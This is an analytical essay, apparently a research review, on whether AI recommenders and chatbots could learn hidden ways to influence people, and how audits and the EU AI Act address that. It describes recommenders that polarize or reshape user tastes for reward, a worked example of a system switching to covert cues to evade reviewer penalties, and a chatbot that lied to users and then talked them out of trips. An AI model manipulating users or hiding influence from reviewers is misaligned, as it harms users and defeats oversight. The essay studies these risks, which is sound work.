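Some evidence suggests that the effects of visible nudges can add up. Boston University's *Do nudges crowd each other out?* describes a field experiment on household electricity use at times of peak demand. One kind of message cut use by 3.8% and another by 2.1%, while households that got both used 6.8% less, slightly more than the sum of the two. But two openly persuasive messages are very different from 50 irrelevant details. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* calls the evidence on how nudges combine "very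 limited" and notes that they can also backfire.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that people respond strongly to many hidden cues. *The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2021) starts from the experiment in which words about old age supposedly made students walk 13% more slowly. If 100 unnoticed cues each had an effect that large, and each was present half the time, walking speed would typically rise or fall by a factor of 1.8. People's walking speed is much more stable than that. So either most of the effects are far smaller, there are few of them, or they interfere with each other.

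Tosh and colleagues also show that if p independent cues are all equally correlated with a behavior, each correlation can be at most 1/√p. With 1,000 cues, each present half the time, the effect of each cue can be at most about d = 0.06.

This rules out a large number of strong channels but leaves room for many tiny ones, which a search like Boix-Adsera and Tessler's would combine. If each of the 100 cues changed walking speed by only 1%, speed would vary randomly by about 5%, which nobody would find strange. But someone who controlled all 100 could make people walk 2.7 times as fast by switching every cue from slow to fast, if the effects still compounded. That is hard to believe for walking, since people can only walk so fast and generally know how fast they want to go. It is easier to believe for a choice between two videos that someone hardly cares about.

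A company could test this directly by randomizing many small details, building the page with the best predicted score and comparing it with an ordinary page on new users. Ascend did something similar with nine elements, but some of them, such as the banner, were conspicuous. A test limited to details that users cannot report would tell us far more about hidden influence.

### Simulated users as a shortcut

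With a good enough model of people, such a search would need much less data from real people, because a program could practice on the model without limit, as Dezfouli's adversary did. Language models are the obvious candidates for this role. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts.

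Models are worse at predicting how large an effect will be. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave people and models the same survey experiment. Several effects went in the same direction for both, but the size of the models' effects varied from model to model. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) cites similar findings and warns that simulated participants are sensitive to changes in the prompt.

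For a search, false alarms are an even bigger problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites an analysis of 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At those rates, a simulation of 1,000 cues of which 50 work would flag about 40 of the 50 that work and almost 800 of the 950 that don't. Only about 5% of the flagged cues would work, which is no better than picking cues from the original list at random.

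In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) ran a larger test with data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. They had three language models answer as each participant. The models predicted people's answers about as accurately as simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

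The models were worst at predicting what people did. In the human data, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11), while one model's simulated people acted much more in line with their beliefs (0.39). When Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite, that model's predictions about beliefs generally shifted in the right direction, but its predictions about action followed no clear pattern.

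Making the simulated people more realistic could also make the estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar participants, the models' answers came closer to the real ones, but the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. For one model's predictions about action, the error grew from 8 points to 44.

All three models were small and dated from 2024 or 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But they would need to be much more accurate to help find hidden channels. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a cue with an effect of 0.02 standard deviations moves the average by half a point, far less than an error of 9 points.

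*Model Hypnosis* suggests that a search on simulated users could also produce a long list of hidden channels, none of which affect people, because typos and lists of animals can influence a language model playing a person. Boix-Adsera and Tessler did not test their texts on human readers, which would be an easy way to see how similarly models and people respond.

Another approach is to predict brain activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a Meta model trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. It predicts brain responses to new videos, sounds and text, including in people it was not trained on. In simulated experiments, it reproduced various established findings. A program could use it to search for pictures or sounds that produce a chosen pattern of activity.

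But TRIBE v2 is a poor tool for finding subtle or very brief cues. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that it has the limits of the scans it was trained on. Those scans track blood flow, which lags behind brain activity by seconds, while a masked word lasts a few hundredths of a second. TRIBE v2 also depends on the features that earlier AI models extract from a video. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) predicted, before testing it, that TRIBE v2 would not register which side of a person's view an image was on, because it averages those features across the picture. If so, it could not help anyone work out where on a screen to put a cue.

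Simulated users would be of limited help to a company that can test its cues on real ones. If a simulation correctly narrowed 1,000 cues to 50 that included every cue that works, the cutoff for statistical significance could be less strict, but testing those 50 at d = 0.02 would still take about 85,000 people per version, compared with 120,000 for the full 1,000. A simulation would be much more useful for searches too large to run on people, such as finding the best of all possible paragraphs or adapting each step of a long conversation to what the person just said. However, its predictions would be least reliable in those searches, because the program would move furthest from the data behind the simulation.

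## Whether training would favor hidden influence, and who could detect it

An optimizer with enough data to find hidden ways to influence people would use them only if doing so raised its score. AI safety researchers have argued in detail that training can reward a system for changing the people it serves. Whether training would also reward hiding that influence is a separate question.

### How changing people can pay

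A recommender is a program that chooses which posts or articles to show. If its score depends on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise the score by predicting better or by making users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the second route "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a shift in the program's data that the program itself causes. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a setting that changes users scores better, the optimizer keeps it, just as Ascend kept a button color.

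In this made-up example, a recommender shows a user one post per round and scores a point for each click. The user clicks on gardening posts 40% of the time. At first they click on celebrity gossip only 10% of the time, but each gossip post they see raises that rate by 20 percentage points, up to a limit of 80%.

| Round | Chance of a click, gardening | Expected clicks so far | Chance of a click, gossip | Expected clicks so far |
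|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.2 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.6 | 70% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 40% | 2.0 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 80% | 6.4 |

An optimizer scored on the next click would show gardening, which the user already likes, in every round. If it were scored on total clicks over all ten rounds, it would choose gossip instead, because gossip changes the user's tastes and earns 60% more clicks than gardening.

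*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The recommender loses 100 points for the first one because Bob dislikes it, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the recommender gains 100 points for each one after that. It is ahead by the third round and has a net gain of 800 points after ten. Bob would never have wanted this material before he changed but always wants it afterward, so asking him whether he is satisfied cannot settle which version of him the recommender should serve.

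Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that could do something similar. By their definition, a program exploits "user tampering" if it makes recommendations it would not make in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's later preferences. Their recommender showed simulated users 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed, loosely based on research with real social media users, that seeing posts from the opposing side would make these users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

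With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leaning. It then recommended mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users were more partisan, and the program collected their clicks on left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, and mostly gave them what they already liked.

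A much simpler program, which recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that training can produce tampering even when a safer strategy earns about as much reward. But random recommendations include posts from the opposing side, so the simpler program also polarized some users by accident. The comparison therefore does not show how well a recommender could do without polarizing anyone.

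*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two programs that made recommendations to simulated users. One was trained on total engagement over ten rounds, and the other only on the next choice. The first scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the second, by pushing users toward tastes that made their choices more predictable. Its recommendations were worth −0.08 when judged by the users' original tastes, compared with 1.99 for the second program's.

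The researchers built all of these simulated users to have changeable tastes, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the program would act on its incentive to manipulate. The results are good evidence that trained systems will exploit changeable tastes if doing so increases their reward, but they don't show how changeable real people are. In the experiments on real feeds, political attitudes changed little or not at all.

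Nothing in these simulations is hidden, either. The user in the gossip example sees every post and may know that their tastes have changed. They probably don't know that the program kept showing them gossip because it changes people. This influence is unrecognized, and it arises without any pressure on the program to conceal anything.

### Removing the incentive

Scoring a recommender only on the next click would solve the problem in the gossip example, but it can make other problems worse. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later, so short-term scoring favors it more than long-term scoring does. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored scoring its recommendations over longer periods.

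Keeping a program short-sighted is also hard. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which "defecting" gained half a point in the current round but lost a full point in the next. They set up the program to maximize only its current-round score, and with ordinary training it defected, as intended. They then trained many copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst with duplicates of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher over time and were duplicated more, so the population often came to give up points now for more points later. A company that compares short-sighted recommenders in a month-long A/B test and keeps the winner could bring back the long-term incentive in the same way.

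As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the copies between parallel environments, so that no copy benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in their simplest tests but not in their simulated news service.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring a program without counting anything it gains by changing the user. In one example, a program is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the program could push them into the river. Under the proposed objective, the program calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way round. In the gossip example, the program would value every gossip post at the original 10% chance of a click. Ten gossip posts would then be worth one click, compared with four for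 ten gardening posts.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in Krueger's simulated news service. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. A program can therefore change people without any incentive to do so.

The calculation also requires knowing how the user's tastes would have developed without the program's influence. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot reveal the effect that the objective is supposed to measure, so designers must rely on assumptions or a simulation. The simplest assumption is that tastes stay fixed, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the program would then keep showing hardly any political posts to someone who had become interested in politics on their own.

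Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead added a penalty for moving users away from both their starting tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. With the penalty, the long-term program's recommendations improved from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by users' starting tastes. But its engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, below even the short-sighted program's. A company that earns money from engagement would therefore have a reason to leave the penalty out.

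The problem is harder because some changes are good, and people use tutors and therapy chatbots in order to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. For example, serving only a person's original wishes can hold them to wishes they would otherwise have outgrown. One of the most cautious objectives allows only behavior that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the program doing nothing, so in Bob's case the program would have to do nothing.

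### Whether a search would prefer open influence

The main argument against a drift toward hidden influence is that other methods work better. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) responds to an article that warned of AI negotiators exploiting unconscious priming. It cites an older meta-analysis in which subliminal advertising correlated only 0.059 with consumers' choices, equivalent to a d of about 0.12. An AI negotiator can flatter people, create urgency, build trust and tailor its arguments to each person, so it seems to have little need for subliminal cues.

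A search tends to find large effects first because they stand out from the noise. Krueger and colleagues also note that a program may never act on an incentive if stronger ones outweigh it. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Training on human approval produced flattery, and a single open conversation changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument.

But the argument is a better guide to what a search finds first than to where it ends up. An optimizer can use both a convenient default and fifty barely noticeable details. Once it has made the large, obvious improvements, only small ones are left. Hidden influence would then be a minor part of what the system does, but still present.

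Penalizing manipulation could increase the share of influence that is hidden. Suppose that openly pressuring customers raises sales by 10 points and a hidden cue raises them by 3. A system optimizing for sales would use the pressure. Now suppose the company subtracts 10 points whenever a reviewer flags manipulation. If reviewers flag the pressure 90% of the time and the hidden cue 5% of the time, the pressure is worth 10 − 9 = 1 point on average and the cue 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points, so the system would switch to the cue. Something like this happened when a filter on training data led a chatbot to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking users out of their trips.

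Users can penalize influence they notice by leaving. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, argue this about deliberate attacks on AI advice. When mistakes are serious and people have time to check, a few conspicuous errors make them stop relying on the system, so an attacker has to be subtle. When little is at stake, people check less and the attacker can be more obvious. If the same holds for optimizers, the pressure to hide influence is weakest in trivial choices, where people are easiest to sway.

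A penalty also cannot make an ineffective hidden channel work. If an honest improvement to the product raised sales by 4 points, it would beat both the pressure and the cue. The reply is therefore convincing for unrecognized influence, such as leaving out a drawback or discouraging a purchase for a false reason, because language models can already influence people this way and the effects can be sizable. It is much less convincing for unseen stimuli, whose effects on real choices may be too small for training to favor them even after a penalty has removed the alternatives.

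### What a comparison group can reveal

Influence that users cannot report may still be easy to measure. An A/B test comparing gossip-heavy feeds with ordinary ones would show their effect on later clicks, whatever users believe about it. An optimizer learns from the same kind of comparison, so if a form of influence reliably guides its search, its data must contain evidence of that influence, which whoever holds the data can in principle find.

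A comparison may show a clear effect only for the finished page as a whole, not for the separate cues on it. It also doesn't show whether a change helped people or confused them, as with Bing's ad background. A company that records only clicks will miss a change in beliefs unless it also surveys people.

Outsiders usually cannot make the comparison, because they have neither the logs nor the power to assign users at random. A company has both, but it may have no reason to look for effects it would rather not know about.

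Effects that differ between individuals are harder to detect, even with full access. If a chatbot words its messages differently for each user, nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved over the same month without it. The company can still switch personalization off for a random group, but comparing group averages may hide effects on individuals. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, so the average political position of its users could have stayed the same. An analyst would have to compare users with the same initial leaning. An average can also miss strong effects on a small group, like the 2% of simulated users whom one chatbot learned to exploit, unless the analyst has some idea of who they are.

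Sometimes there is no unaffected group to compare with. When people on X turned off the algorithm, for example, they kept following accounts it had led them to follow. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, which they admit is only an approximation. A company could do better by keeping a random group of new users out of the optimized system from their first day, though that group would still read what people using the system write.

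### Auditing the rewards people receive

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to look for steering in records of people's behavior. They studied two tasks of the kind Dezfouli's adversaries had manipulated, a choice between two options and a test of self-control. They fitted people's choices with a neural network that had only four internal units, few enough for researchers to work out how it behaves.

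The audit measures where the network's preference would settle if a person kept choosing one option and getting no reward. This point was −0.24 without an adversary and +1.11 with one. If the scale is the log-odds of choosing the same option again, the chance of doing so rose from about 44% to 75%. Steered people would then tend to stay with an option that no longer gave rewards, while others would tend to leave it. An auditor would calculate this point for each user and flag anyone whose value drifted outside the normal range.

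This method needs only a log of choices and rewards, not access to the program that set the rewards. But George and colleagues base their claim that it is "deployable" on two laboratory tasks, in which every choice and reward was clearly defined. It is much less clear what counts as an unrewarded choice in a social media feed. The auditor must also find people whom nobody has steered in order to establish the normal range.

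The audit could also be misused. The same measurements, taken before any steering began, predicted how susceptible people would be, with a correlation of −0.60. A company could therefore find vulnerable users with the same information a regulator could use to protect them.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

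- The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

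A company could break this rule without meaning to distort anyone's behavior, because an "effect" is enough. But the word "purposefully" fits poorly with an optimizer that started manipulating people on its own. Whether the rule covers such a system may depend largely on what counts as subliminal.

The EU AI Act does not define "subliminal techniques." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's guidelines describe them as inherently covert, operating outside conscious awareness and bypassing people's rational defenses. But the guidelines also apply the Act's ban when people know about the technique and cannot resist it.

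The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* leave scientific research on subliminal stimuli outside the ban. But the exclusion for product research and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not rely on it for an A/B test on live users. The Commission also expects companies that offer general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation.

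Scholars disagreed about the term while the law was still a draft. Some wanted legislators to remove it or define it more precisely. In the Huawei-funded paper *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) kept the term but argued for the broad reading, which also covers visible influence that people are unlikely to recognize. On that reading, a company that used repeated A/B tests to find its most influential message would be using a subliminal technique.

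Bermúdez and colleagues' best argument is that the narrow reading would ban something that hardly works while permitting most of the AI influence that worries people. The obvious objection is that the broad reading covers a great deal of ordinary marketing, since few people know how any professional advertisement works. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that the ban applies only to techniques that distort behavior and are likely to cause harm. That is a fair answer, but it means those other conditions would decide most of what is banned. The draft law they discussed did not mention manipulative or deceptive techniques. The law now does, so there is less need to stretch the word "subliminal" to cover them.

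The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case must be assessed individually, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A regulator would have to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. If nobody noticed the influence, the best evidence would be a randomized comparison, and the company under investigation may be the only one able to run it.
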